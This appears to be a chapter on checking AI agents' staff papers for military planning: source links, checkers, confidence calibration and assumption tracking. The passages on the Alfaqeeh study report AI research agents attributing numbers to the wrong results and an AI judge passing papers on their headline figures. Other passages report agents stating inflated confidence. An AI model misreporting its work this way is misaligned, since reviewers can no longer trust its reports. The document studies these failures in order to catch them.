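A tool can also add links after the draft is complete by showing the model each claim with the source documents and asking which lines support it. This requires one more pass through the documents, but it works on drafts without links, including those written by people.

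In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) measured how often such links fail. They work with journalists who extract officers' names from police use-of-force files and often read dozens of pages by hand to confirm one answer. They took 500 question-document pairs from each of five public collections, which cover research papers, Wikipedia articles, legal contracts and medical texts. A model answered each question from the whole document and then listed the sentences behind its answer. The researchers then put the same question to a model that saw only those sentences, and counted the link as failed if the answer changed.

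| Model that chose the sentences | Links that reproduced the answer, range over the five collections | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65–79% | 26% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59–71% | 35% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 37–68% | 47% |

Lin and colleagues summarise this as roughly half of model-generated links failing, but their figures support that only for Gemini 2 Flash. All three models are well behind those in use in late 2026, and the paper does not repeat this test with a current one. A link can also fail because the listed sentences are relevant but incomplete, for example if they give an officer's name but leave out the incident.

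Software that picked the sentences most similar to the question and answer, without querying a model, needed far more text. Even when it returned a tenth of the document, those sentences were enough to reproduce the answer in only 49 to 78% of cases.

### Searching for the smallest sufficient passage

Lin and colleagues then used their test to search for what they call a verifiable provenance, a set of sentences that is enough on its own for the same model to give an answer equivalent to the one it gave from the full text. The set is minimal if removing any one sentence changes the answer. In their notation, a subset P of the full text T qualifies when L(P, Q) is equivalent to L(T, Q), where L is the model and Q is the question.

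A text of n sentences has 2ⁿ subsets, so testing all of them is infeasible. Removing one sentence at a time and asking the question again took more than two hours on research papers of about 9,000 tokens and cost over 100 times as much as answering the question once.

Their tool, BLIP, does this faster. It divides the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by relevance to the question and answer. It adds blocks in that order until the model gives the original answer again, and switches to a halving search if the top blocks are not enough. It then trims the remaining text by deleting one sentence, then two, then four, for as long as the answer stays the same. When a deletion changes the answer, BLIP restores the deleted text and goes back to deleting single sentences.

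BLIP's passages made up 3 to 11% of the document, and finding them cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as answering the question. Each search took about four to ten seconds. Every passage reproduced its answer, as the method guarantees. On two sets of data tables with known correct rows, BLIP found exactly those rows for 96 to 100% of questions, while asking a model for the rows succeeded for 58 to 83%. In a small test, eight people used the passages to check answers and rated them 4.75 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.1 for passages from similarity search.

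If an order has 200 claims and each needs one eight-second search, the searches take about 27 minutes in sequence and less in parallel, which is time a staff could spare.

Keeping only the smallest passage that reproduces the answer can hide a limit in the bridge report. If the question is Bridge 4's rating, the first sentence alone reproduces "70 tonnes", so BLIP would delete the second, which allows only one vehicle at a time. The link would pass the test, but the reviewer would see the rating without its limit. Asking whether the battalion can send a vehicle across every 45 seconds would keep both sentences, because a model needs the second to answer no. Showing the passage highlighted within its full paragraph also helps, and some participants in the BLIP study asked for a way to widen passages.

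The method also works poorly for some questions. Lin and colleagues point out that if a text lists the numbers 1 to 5 and the question asks for their average, the single number 3 is a minimal provenance. An agent that averaged the enemy reserve's speed across five sightings could link the result only to the one sighting that matched the average. Derived figures need a record of the calculation instead.

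### How links fail

Invented references are the easiest failure to catch, because the identifier doesn't match any source. But a missing source doesn't prove that a figure was invented, since the figure may come from work that nobody saved. In a headquarters, that might be a bridge rating from a radio call that nobody logged. Directive 206's rule on keeping records of telephone calls exists for that kind of source.

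Much more often the source is real but does not support the claim. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 audit of AI search engines in which citations fully supported only about half of the generated sentences. The engineers' report would have this problem if it were the only source linked to the whole river-crossing sentence.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied a subtler case, in which the number is correct but belongs to something else. They used a public benchmark where nine AI agents each attempted 15 open research problems, ran their own experiments and wrote papers. An AI judge passed only 21 of the 135 papers on research integrity, and the obvious explanation was that the agents had made numbers up. Annotators then checked 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand against the result files the agents had saved. They found that 158 had proper support,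 45 were settings or extraction errors, and 53 were unsupported.

Six of the 53 unsupported numbers had no source in the files. The other 47 were in the files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. One agent reported a standard deviation as an error rate. Another gave 1.57 as the overhead of its method, when the 1.57 in its files was the duration in seconds of one step. After adjusting for how they had drawn the sample, the researchers estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were misattributed. One annotator later relabelled 20 of the claims without seeing the earlier labels, and the two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time. Every change was towards "wrong source", so the original labels may understate how often numbers were misattributed.

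The same mistake is easy to make in staff papers. For example, the 60 tonnes in record 1 might be the tank's weight without the mine plough it will carry on this operation. A search for "60 tonnes" in the vehicle data would still find a match.

A model may recall a figure from its training, write it down, and only then look for a source passage that contains it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite research showing that a model's stated reasoning need not reflect the process that produced its answer. This matters less for the claim itself, because a passage that supports the claim does so however the model reached it. But a search for a figure already written down can miss text that qualifies it. An agent looking for "45 seconds" stops when it finds that figure and may never read the next paragraph, which gives a longer interval for night crossings.

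BLIP also works backwards from the answer, which can lead it to a coincidental match. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a model asked when a paper appeared produces the right year from a reference-list entry for a different paper that happens to have the same year. That entry passes the test, and Lin and colleagues conclude that only a person can tell it from a real source. The Consulted field is a partial defence because software can use it to flag any document that the agent first opened after writing the sentence that cites it.

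A link can also keep working after its document goes out of date. Eswaran and colleagues found stale or undated information in 4.5 to 17% of AI-written market reports, depending on the model. In another 6 to 10%, the model failed to reconcile conflicting sources. One report gave a token's record price as $0.195 without mentioning that another tool had returned $0.1812. A single link makes such conflicts harder to notice, because it shows the reader only the source that agrees with the claim.

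If a second engineer report on Wednesday cut the rating of Bridge 4 to 50 tonnes, the link to Tuesday's report would still open on the same words, but the 60-tonne vehicles could not use the bridge at all. Under ODNI's 2011 standard, one purpose of citation fields is finding the judgements affected when a source changes or loses credibility. ODNI has a separate policy memorandum on revised or recalled intelligence products. A staff tool that stores links as data can find the affected claims by listing every claim that cites the old report on Bridge 4 when a new one arrives.

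The last failure, counting one source several times, gets worse as more agents are involved. Suppose a patrol reports that the enemy reserve is 60 kilometres away. One agent copies this into the intelligence summary, another puts it in the running estimate, and a third cites the patrol, the summary and the estimate in the order. The reader sees three sources, but all three rest on one patrol report. The agents in the staff college experiment could easily have made this error, because the one that wrote the final brief saw only what other agents had written.

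Counting the same report more than once can make an officer much too confident. Suppose the staff began with even odds that the reserve was there, and that a report of the reserve is four times as likely if it is there as if it is not. One report raises the probability to 4/5, or 80%. Three independent reports would raise it to 64/65, or about 98%. An officer who counts one patrol three times would therefore be about 98% sure on evidence that justifies 80%.

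Directive 206 addresses this by telling analysts to cite the most original source available and encouraging a summary statement that says which sources actually corroborate each other. Software can enforce the rule by following every link back until it reaches something no agent wrote, then counting the distinct origins. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found a similar problem in the checker they built for their numbers. Partway through, they noticed that it was treating copies of the agents' own finished papers as evidence, so a number could have been checked against itself. They then excluded all such text, along with the agents' notes and code, and accepted only result files.

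### What automatic checks catch

Some checks need no judgement. Software can confirm that the cited document exists, that the quoted words appear in the stated paragraph, that no newer version has replaced the document, and that the arithmetic is correct. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a tool called statcheck, which recomputed about 250,000 published statistical results in psychology and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. But recalculation doesn't catch wrong inputs, such as a daylight speed used for a night march.

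Checking that a number appears somewhere in the source files is almost useless when there are many files. This check accepted 87 to 95% of the unsupported numbers in the research papers. When the researchers substituted values they knew to be wrong, 88% of those also matched a number in the files.

Their rule-based checker therefore tests the label as well as the number. It gathers the words around the claim and compares them with the words that label each matching entry. The score is the number of words in common, divided by the square root of the number of words in either, times the square root of the number of words in the claim:

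s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

Here C is the set of words around the claim and E is the set of words that label the entry. Suppose a claim has the words "bridge", "4" and "rating", and two entries both contain the number 70. The entry labelled "bridge 4 rating tonnes" shares three words with the claim, out of four distinct words between them, and scores 3 / (2 × 1.73) = 0.87. The entry labelled "bridge 3 length metres" shares one word out of six and scores 1 / (2.45 × 1.73) = 0.24. The checker therefore ranks the rating of bridge 4 above the length of bridge 3 as the source for the claim.

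To guard against coincidence, the checker also replaces the number with ten nearby values and scores each in the same way. It certifies a claim only if the real number's score reaches a set threshold and exceeds those of all ten substitutes.

The researchers compared this checker with Claude Opus 5.5, which read the guide the annotators had used, the claim in context and the three best-matching entries. They tested both on 129 claims that neither had been tuned on. Human annotators had found support for 94 of these and none for the other 35.

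| Check | Supported claims it accepted, of 94 | Unsupported claims it accepted, of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| The number appears somewhere | 94 | 33 |
| Rule-based checker | 51 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91 | 11 |
| Both the checker and Claude accept | 51 | 1 |

Claude accepted nearly all the supported claims, but it also accepted too many unsupported ones. On the full set of labelled claims, it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported claims (36%), while the rule-based checker accepted seven. All 19 unsupported claims Claude accepted used real numbers from the wrong entry. When both methods accepted a claim, they were almost always right.

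The rule-based checker is stricter than the table suggests, because the researchers deliberately oversampled claims it certifies. After they corrected for that, it certified about a third of the supported claims and 23% of all claims. Between 57 and 72% of the claims it did not certify were supported, so a staff should take "not certified" to mean that a person still has to check the claim.

If the checker certifies 23% of the claims in a 200-claim order, 154 remain to be traced. At three minutes each, tracing them takes 7.7 hours, compared with ten hours for all 200. Claude's verdicts could help sort the remaining claims, since it was right about 80% of the time when it accepted a claim that the checker had not certified.

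These rates come from research papers with thousands of machine-written result files, and the rates for staff papers may be better or worse. The checker skips whole numbers because in research papers they are mostly counts and years, but almost every number in an order is whole, such as 70 tonnes, 80 vehicles or 60 kilometres. The checker also works poorly on dense grids of similar values, such as movement tables, because the substitutes match as well as the real number. A staff would have to adapt the rules and measure their performance again.

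Spot-checking only the most prominent numbers can make a paper seem better sourced than it is. The benchmark's AI judge rated the papers by one agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5.5, almost as highly as those by the second-best agent. Yet the rule-based checker certified only 14% of the agent's numbers, compared with 63% and 76% for the two OpenAI agents. The judge had checked only two or three number-tracing criteria per paper, and the agent mostly got its headline figures right. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that the agent's other numbers were much harder to trace, but they have not hand-labelled enough of its claims to be sure.

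General quality scores from AI judges are weaker still, and in the cryptocurrency study they agreed only loosely with human experts. Eswaran and colleagues report better results from a classifier that looked for seven specific kinds of fault and matched human labels 93% of the time. But each fault appeared in only about 7% of reports on average, so a classifier that never flagged anything might have scored about as well, depending on how they calculated agreement.

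None of these checks finds the fault in the river crossing. The engineers' report exists, the words match, the 70 belongs to Bridge 4, and 80 × 45 seconds is one hour. A second model checking whether the report supports a 70-tonne rating would correctly find that it does. To find the fault, the tool has to check for conditions that the passage states and the claim leaves out. Here the condition is that vehicles cross one at a time. It gets its own record, and the end of the crossing moves to 0420. The battalion is still across an hour and 40 minutes before the reserve could arrive, but "by 0400" is wrong, and any unit that relied on it needs a new time.

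### When the checker resembles the drafter

A second model helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first one's. If a draft has 20 unsupported claims and the checker wrongly accepts 36% of them, about seven get through. Another checker with the same error rate but independent mistakes would cut that to two or three. A second run of the same model would probably catch far fewer of those seven. On the research benchmark, the official judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, graded every paper four times, and all four runs agreed on 90% of the criteria. That agreement shows the judge is consistent, but it could still be making the same mistakes each time.

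BLIP's design has this weakness because the model that gave the answer also decides whether the passage reproduces it. A model that misreads a table heading in the full document is likely to misread it in the extract too. The link then passes the test, and the reviewer sees a wrong answer with a passage cited in support. Using a different model for the second reading would be a simple change.

Different models do disagree. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the papers that GPT-6 Astra had graded, with the same instructions and criteria. The two agreed on about 82% of the criteria, but Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 papers on integrity and GPT-6 Astra passed six. The two judges ran in different software, which may explain part of the gap, and nobody established which was right in each case.

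A model acting as judge may also favour drafts by its own kind, and the paper cites earlier research in which models recognised and preferred their own writing. This test showed little sign of such bias, though thirty papers are too few to settle the matter. GPT-6 Astra ranked the OpenAI agents first, but so did Claude and the rule-based checker, which contains no language model. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also cite a 2026 study of models reviewing other models' work, which found that a reviewer's ability matters as much as its independence. A weak model from another company may therefore be a worse checker than a strong one from the same company.

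Two models can also make the same mistake because they see the same evidence. In the research test, Claude saw only the three entries that the rule-based search had chosen, so it could not have found a better one elsewhere. A checker that reads only the passage the drafter linked has the same limitation. It can confirm that Tuesday's report gives 70 tonnes, but it will miss Wednesday's report, which gives 50. To find Wednesday's report, the checker has to search the staff's files for everything on Bridge 4, starting from the claim and without the drafter's link.

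## Stating how sure each claim is

If a draft places the enemy reserve 60 kilometres from Bridge 4 and labels the claim "high confidence", a reader could take the label to mean that the patrol behind the report is dependable, that the reserve is very probably there, or that the staff has plenty of good evidence. Any one of these can be true without the others. A dependable patrol may have seen the reserve at dusk, through rain, and a staff may think the reserve has probably stayed put from yesterday's sighting alone. The officer's response also depends on which is weak. A doubtful source calls for a second one, thin evidence for another look, and a low probability perhaps for a different plan. The format therefore needs separate fields for source reliability, probability and strength of evidence.

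### Grading the source and the report

The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed a two-part grade for this purpose, the Admiralty code, during the Second World War, and NATO still uses it. A letter grades the source on its past record, and a number grades how likely the information is to be true.

| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
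| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

If the patrol has usually been right before, and its sighting fits what the staff knows but no other source has confirmed it, the report is B2. F means the source has no record, and 6 means there is nothing to compare the information to, so software that converts the scale to numbers should not rank F below E or 6 below 5. An AI agent that copies the sighting into an estimate should copy the B2 and not add its own grade, because the agent is not a new source.

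People struggle to judge the letter and the number separately. In 1968 Baker and colleagues found that people assigning the codes mostly chose matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3, which makes the second character nearly redundant. People reading the codes struggle too. In 1975 Samet gave US Army captains reports with different grades and had them choose which of two camps was more likely to come under attack. The captains also separately put a probability on each grade. In about a third of cases, the probabilities were equal or contradicted the choice.

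Analysts' ratings can also depend on whether they are asked about accuracy or trustworthiness. Seventy-four Canadian and British intelligence analysts judged information graded E1 (the worst source, a confirmed report) more likely to be accurate than information graded A5 (the best source, an improbable report), but they judged the A5 information more trustworthy. The designers of a staff tool that merged the letter and number into one score would have to choose which of these two qualities it measured.

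### Likelihood and confidence in Directive 203

Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts to explain the uncertainty in their major judgements in terms of likelihood and confidence. Likelihood is how probable it is that an event happens or a condition holds. Confidence concerns the basis for the judgement: the logic, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analyst's understanding of the topic. Analysts must express likelihood using one of two sets of terms.

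| Probability | One set | The other set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

The directive strongly discourages mixing the sets and requires a disclaimer on any product that does so. It also forbids putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. An intelligence officer might therefore write: "The reserve is probably still 60 kilometres from Bridge 4. We have low confidence in this judgement, because it rests on one sighting at dusk." The rules do not bind a battalion staff, but the bands are easy to borrow. Neighbouring bands share an endpoint, so 80% could be "likely" or "very likely". A record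 should therefore store the number, and software should print the word.

The confidence half of the directive has worked less well. A National Intelligence University paper (2024), with information up to April 2019, reports that the directive never defined the confidence levels. Most agencies settled on high, moderate and low, but disagreed about the criteria. All gave most weight to source quality, and some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. Senior readers found the results confusing, and "moderate" appeared to be the default for most products, which would make the label little help in choosing between claims.

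Likelihood and confidence must also be consistent with each other. According to the same paper, it is nonsensical to write that one country will "almost certainly" invade another and then claim low confidence. Evidence so thin that the true chance could be anywhere from 50% to 100% does not justify "almost certainly". A staff tool can flag such pairs.

In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried something close to the proposed format, with a percentage for each judgement and a letter for the analyst's confidence in the sources, but later dropped it. A staff could avoid much of the argument over confidence levels by recording the reasons for them: how many independent origins the claim has, how old the newest one is, and what the staff does not know. Software can fill in the first two from the source links.

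### Where an AI agent's figure comes from

An intelligence officer who writes "80%" next to a claim can explain the number when asked, but what an AI agent's "80%" means depends on how the software produced it.

The easiest method is to have the model state its confidence as a figure. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three methods that rely on such figures, and in all three the stated confidence consistently exceeded the agents' success rate. The paper attributes this to agents' tendency to justify actions they have already committed to. The figures were still useful for ranking, but not as probabilities.

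Another method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the claim comes back. Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, combine this count with a check of the claim itself:

confidence = α × (share of repeated answers containing the claim) + (1 − α) × (score from the check)

The weight α, between 0 and 1, is tuned on questions with known answers. If eight of ten fresh drafts put the reserve at 60 kilometres and the check gives 0.9, then with α at 0.5 the claim scores 0.85.

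Repetition tests whether the model interprets its evidence consistently. If the patrol misread its map, all ten drafts will repeat its wrong figure of 60 kilometres, and the claim will still score 1.0 for agreement. Several agents can also agree on a wrong claim because their failures are correlated. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists this as false consensus, and one of its remedies is to keep dissenting views on record.

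*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* compares ways of scoring agreement in long texts, using five models and two sets of questions. Taking cost into account, it recommends testing whether each repeated answer, taken whole, implies the claim. It also found that using the scores to choose what to include made the final text more accurate. Uncertain claims are harder to leave out of an order, because the least certain one, perhaps the reserve's position, may be the one the commander most needs.

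The third method uses an estimator, software fitted to claims already known to be true or false. A simple one corrects the model's raw figure. If claims the model marked 95% were true 80% of the time, the estimator prints 80%. Other researchers train the language model itself with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for figures that match the facts. *LoVeC* (2025) does this for confidence figures in long texts. *DualStake* (2026) trains research agents to give one figure for their evidence and another for their answer, which resembles the directive's separation of confidence from likelihood.

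### What calibration means

Confidence figures are well calibrated if 80% of the claims marked 80% are true, 95% of those marked 95% are true, and so on. To test this, a staff needs past claims that somebody has since checked. Here is an invented set of 50, all from the same drafting agent.

| Stated | Claims | True | Actual share | Squared errors, added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 | 16 | 80% | 16 × 0.05² + 4 × 0.95² = 3.65 |
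| 80% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 14 × 0.20² + 6 × 0.80² = 4.40 |
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 6 × 0.40² + 4 × 0.60² = 2.40 |

Expected calibration error is the average gap between the stated and actual shares, weighted by the number of claims in each row. Here it is (20 × 0.15 + 20 × 0.10 + 10 × 0) / 50 = 0.10. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each claim's stated probability and its outcome, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Here it is (3.65 + 4.40 + 2.40) / 50 = 0.209. A perfect score is 0, and marking every claim 50% would score 0.25.

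Neither calibration error nor Brier score alone measures whether the labels help a reviewer. Of the 50 claims, 36 are true, so an agent that marked every claim 72% would have a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.202, slightly better than the real agent's. Its labels would be useless for deciding what to check. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* also points out this weakness of constant figures. Correcting the real agent's figures to 80%, 70% and 60% brings its calibration error to zero and its Brier score to 0.196, but leaves the claims ranked in the same order.

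AUROC measures how well confidence figures sort true claims from false ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher figure than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5, and the agent in the table scores 0.60, so its labels sort claims only a little better than chance.

Small samples also limit what a staff can learn. In a sample of 20 claims with a true rate of 80%, chance alone can move the observed share by about 18 percentage points either way. A staff would need a few hundred checked claims to correct an agent's figures with any precision, and would have to start again when the vendor changed the model.

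### How well calibrated models are

*DualStake* cites work from 2022 and 2023 in which models' stated confidence often matched their accuracy better than the probabilities they assigned to their words did. Those models are several generations old, so the results are dated.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on six sets of questions, with most of the analysis preregistered. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists have long found in people. In one test, models guessed a person's age at death and gave the probability that the guess was within a set number of years. For a margin of one year, they stated 34.2% on average, but the true probability was 9.6%.

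Across that test as a whole, stated confidence matched accuracy much more closely for models trained to reason step by step. Five of them had an average stated confidence of 53.5% and scored 54.2%, while six ordinary chat models averaged 66.5% and scored 52.8%. Newer models have replaced all eleven and may do better still. If the hard–easy pattern carries over to staff work, though, an agent's confidence may be too low for a bridge rating it only has to look up and too high for its estimate of the enemy's speed.

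Those questions each had one short answer. Results are more mixed when answers are split into separate claims. Abbasli and colleagues divided the answers of six models into claims of at most fifteen words and scored each one. On trivia questions, their method gave GPT-4o a calibration error of 0.006. A simpler score, based on the probabilities the model assigned to its words, had an error of 0.090 but did better on the Brier score (0.163 against 0.208) and at sorting right from wrong (0.765 against 0.623). The comparison is rough because the simpler score covered whole answers, but it shows that a well-calibrated score can still be weak at sorting right from wrong.

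On questions built around popular misconceptions, the method's error for GPT-4o rose to 0.412. The reported figures suggest that the confidence scores were too low, although Abbasli and colleagues attribute the error to the model confidently repeating falsehoods. They report an error rate of 0.002 among accepted claims, averaged as the bar for acceptance is lowered, so the graders must have marked nearly every claim correct. In that case, a gap of 0.412 between confidence and accuracy can arise only if the confidence scores were too low. Models do state false claims confidently, as their overconfidence on hard questions shows, but this result is poor evidence of that.

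Training can make long texts more accurate. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained models to write out their claims with a confidence figure for each, and report that accuracy per claim rose by up to 39.9% on AI-written biographies. This gain in accuracy doesn't show whether claims marked 90% are right 90% of the time.

Biographies are also easier to grade than plans. *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (2026) points out that open-ended research reports have no correct answer to calibrate against, and neither do many judgements in an estimate. Exercises at training centres could partly solve this. The controllers know afterwards where the opposing force was, how fast it moved and when each column crossed, so a staff could compare its agent's figures with the record.

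### Combining uncertain claims

The conclusion that the battalion can cross before the reserve arrives rests on several claims, and even fairly sure ones combine into something much less sure. Suppose the staff is 90% sure of the bridge rating, 80% sure of the reserve's position and 80% sure of its speed. If the three are independent, meaning that an error in one makes an error in another no more or less likely, the probability that all three hold is

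0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.576

An officer who reads three reassuring labels may not notice that there is a 42% chance that at least one of them is wrong.

If the position and the speed come from the same patrol, and the patrol either identified the right column or followed the wrong one, the two claims are either both true or both false. The probability that all three claims hold is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so sharing a source seems to have raised it.

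It has made the plan more dangerous. With vehicles crossing one at a time, the last one clears the bridge at 0420. Suppose the reserve is really 30 kilometres away if the claim about its position is wrong, and moves at 40 km/h if the claim about its speed is wrong. If only one claim is wrong, a reserve that starts at 0300 takes 90 minutes and arrives at 0430, ten minutes after the last vehicle has crossed. If both are wrong, it takes 45 minutes and arrives at 0345, with 35 of the 80 vehicles still to cross.

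| | Independent | Same patrol |
|---|---|---|
| All three claims hold | 0.576 | 0.72 |
| Position and speed both wrong | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Rating holds, and position and speed are not both wrong | 0.9 × 0.96 = 0.864 | 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72 |

The last row is the one that matters to the commander, because the plan can survive one mistake about the reserve but not two. A single probability that all claims hold doesn't show how likely two mistakes are. A staff that does not know how the errors are related can say only that the probability that all three claims hold is between 0.5, if no two errors occur together, and 0.8, if they overlap as much as possible.

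Software can do this arithmetic once each record has a source link, by grouping claims with the same origin and testing what happens if that origin is wrong. The drafting agent can also introduce a shared error. If it misread the grid references in every report it handled, claims from unrelated patrols would all be wrong. The arithmetic also leaves out any condition that has no record.

### Choosing what to check

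Of the 50 claims, 14 were false. An officer with time to check ten would find about three false claims by picking at random, and four by checking the ten marked 60%. Checking all 30 claims marked 60% or 80% would find ten. The other four are marked 95%, so an officer who trusts that label would not check them. The labels save time only if the agent's errors are concentrated among the claims it marks with low confidence, and here they barely are.

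The officer should also consider how serious a mistake would be. If the agent is 90% sure of the bridge rating and only 60% sure that exactly 80 vehicles have to cross, the officer should still check the rating first. Being wrong by two vehicles adds two minutes to the crossing, while being wrong about the rating could leave the tanks on the near bank.

The officer should also spend some of the checking time on claims marked as nearly certain. If four of the 20 claims marked 95% are false, checking five at random gives a 72% chance of finding at least one false claim. If only one were false, as the label implies, the chance would be 25%. Finding an error in the sample is therefore a good reason to check the other 15.

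## Recording assumptions and watching them

Record 10 in the river-crossing example is the assumption that the enemy reserve does not start before 0300. It cannot have a source link, because no document can establish what the enemy will do that night. A sighting report might make the assumption more plausible, but it would contain nothing about 0300.

Other assumptions never reach the list. For example, the river was rising when the engineers inspected Bridge 4 on Tuesday. If it has since damaged the bridge, the crossing plan will fail even if every looked-up fact in it has a sound source. Neither the draft nor the engineers' report mentions this possibility. Each assumption therefore needs its own record, so the staff can see what depends on it and notice when it no longer holds.

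### Which assumptions to record

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) requires an assumption to be logical, realistic and necessary for planning to continue. It also says planners must not use an assumption to remove a critical problem, such as something the enemy can do, or to credit their own side with unrealistic abilities. "The reserve does not move before 0300" could pass if the intelligence officer thinks the reserve needs several hours' notice to move. "The reserve does not move at all" would fail, because it removes the problem the plan has to solve. The necessity requirement also excludes anything the staff can find out, such as how many vehicles the battalion has.

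These tests give a planner little help with a borderline case. In *The Joker Is Wild*, Marshall (2011), a retired brigadier general, objected that no American doctrinal publication explained how to tell whether an assumption was valid. Marshall proposed rating each assumption on six scales instead: how probable it is, how critical it is, how much operational risk it carries, how sensitive the outcome is to a small change in it, how soon it matters, and how much of the missing information the staff already has. An assumption that is almost certain or almost impossible needs a second look, because the staff may have stated it badly.

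Sensitivity is the easiest of the six to calculate. With vehicles crossing one at a time, the last one clears the bridge at 0420. The enemy reserve needs three hours to get there, so the plan works if the reserve leaves any time after 0120. The drafter's 0300 is 100 minutes stricter than necessary, which also protects the plan against a faster enemy, because a reserve that left at 0300 would have to average 45 km/h to arrive by 0420. The number of vehicles matters much less, since the battalion could bring 100 more and still be across by 0600.

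RAND, an American research institute, developed Assumption-Based Planning for the US Army, originally to test ideas about warfare up to 30 years ahead. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) calls an assumption important if its negation would lead to significant changes in the plan. Dewar's 2002 book of the same name renames these "load-bearing" assumptions and concentrates on those that are also vulnerable, meaning that plausible events could overturn them.

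The RAND definition of an assumption is wider than the doctrinal one because it covers any assertion about the future that underlies the plan, including those that planners would call facts. The bridge's rating is a fact about Tuesday, but it becomes an assumption once the plan relies on it for a later night. Planners applying doctrine's necessity test could easily miss this, because few would stop work to ask whether a bridge that stood on Tuesday is still standing.

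For each load-bearing, vulnerable assumption, the method produces up to three things. A signpost is an event or threshold that warns the assumption is failing. A shaping action is meant to make the assumption come true, or occasionally to make it fail if that would help. A hedging action prepares for its failure. In Dewar's example of a dinner date and an unreliable car, having the car repaired beforehand is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's is a hedging action. In the crossing, a feint that holds the reserve in place would be a shaping action, and having the column ready to start at 0230 would be a hedging action. Dewar also warns that a plan's own solutions bring new assumptions. The feint works only if the enemy believes it, so that assumption needs a record too.

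Dewar describes the method as mainly a "post-planning" tool that starts from an existing plan, which suits a staff that has just received a finished draft from an AI agent. It suits a battalion less well, because Dewar and colleagues judged it more effective the closer the planners are to the top of an organisation, and a battalion is near the bottom. A battalion staff with a few hours to plan would probably adopt the signposts and hedges and skip the longer exercise of imagining future worlds.

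### What the record holds

The engineers' one-vehicle limit became record 13, so the assumption about the bridge is record 14. Record 15 is a line in the intelligence annex stating that the reserve reaches Bridge 4 no earlier than 0600. It rests on records 10 and 11. Record 16, the last in the example, is A Company's task to secure the approach to the bridge by 0230. It rests on the overall conclusion in record 12. The crossing is set for early Thursday.

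| Field | Record 10 | Record 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The reserve does not start before 0300 | Bridge 4 is as the engineers found it on Tuesday at 1500 |
| What rests on it directly | 12 (the battalion gets across first), 15 (arrival no earlier than 0600) | 2 (70-tonne rating), 13 (one vehicle at a time) |
| Sign that it is false | Reserve vehicles on the road to the bridge before 0300 | A report of a strike or flood damage, or visible movement in the span |
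| Who watches | Intelligence officer, with a drone over the road | Scout platoon, from the near bank |
| Last checked | Wednesday 2200, vehicles in place | Tuesday 1500 |
| Lapses | Thursday 0300 | Thursday 0420, when the last vehicle is across |
| If it fails | Start crossing at 0230 | Move to another crossing site |

An assumption lapses when the staff learns the answer or when the plan no longer depends on it. By 0300 the reserve has either left or not, so record 10 can close. The assumption that the bridge will hold has to stay open until the last vehicle has crossed.

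The sign has to reach the staff while there is still time to act. Suppose the reserve leaves at 0100 and arrives at 0400, when the original draft had the last vehicle crossing. With vehicles crossing one at a time, 20 of the 80 would still be waiting. If the drone operator reports the movement by 0130, the commander has an hour to bring the start forward to 0230, and the last vehicle clears the bridge at 0350, ten minutes ahead of the reserve. If the report arrives at 0245, the crossing cannot finish before 0405. This is why Marshall's tracking matrix ties each assumption to a decision point as well as to the information that would settle it.

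Dewar and colleagues add that a signpost should be unambiguous and hard for an opponent to fake. If the enemy left dummy vehicles in the reserve's assembly area, a drone watching only that area might miss the real ones leaving, so watching the road is safer.

### Marking what depends on a failed assumption

Once the records list what they depend on, software can follow the links. AI researchers built programs of this kind, called truth maintenance systems, in the 1970s and 1980s. If the drone sees the reserve leave at 0100, the procedure is as follows.

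1. The intelligence officer marks record 10 as false, links the drone report and enters 0100 as the new departure time.
2. The software looks for record 10 in the "Rests on" field of every other record. It finds records 12 and 15 and marks them for review.
3. It then looks for records that rest on the ones it has just marked. Record 16 rests on record 12, so A Company's task gets a mark. Nothing rests on records 15 or 16, and the search stops.
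4. It repeats the calculations with the new value. The reserve now arrives at 0100 plus three hours, which is 0400, and the last vehicle still clears the bridge at 0420. The plan is 20 minutes short.
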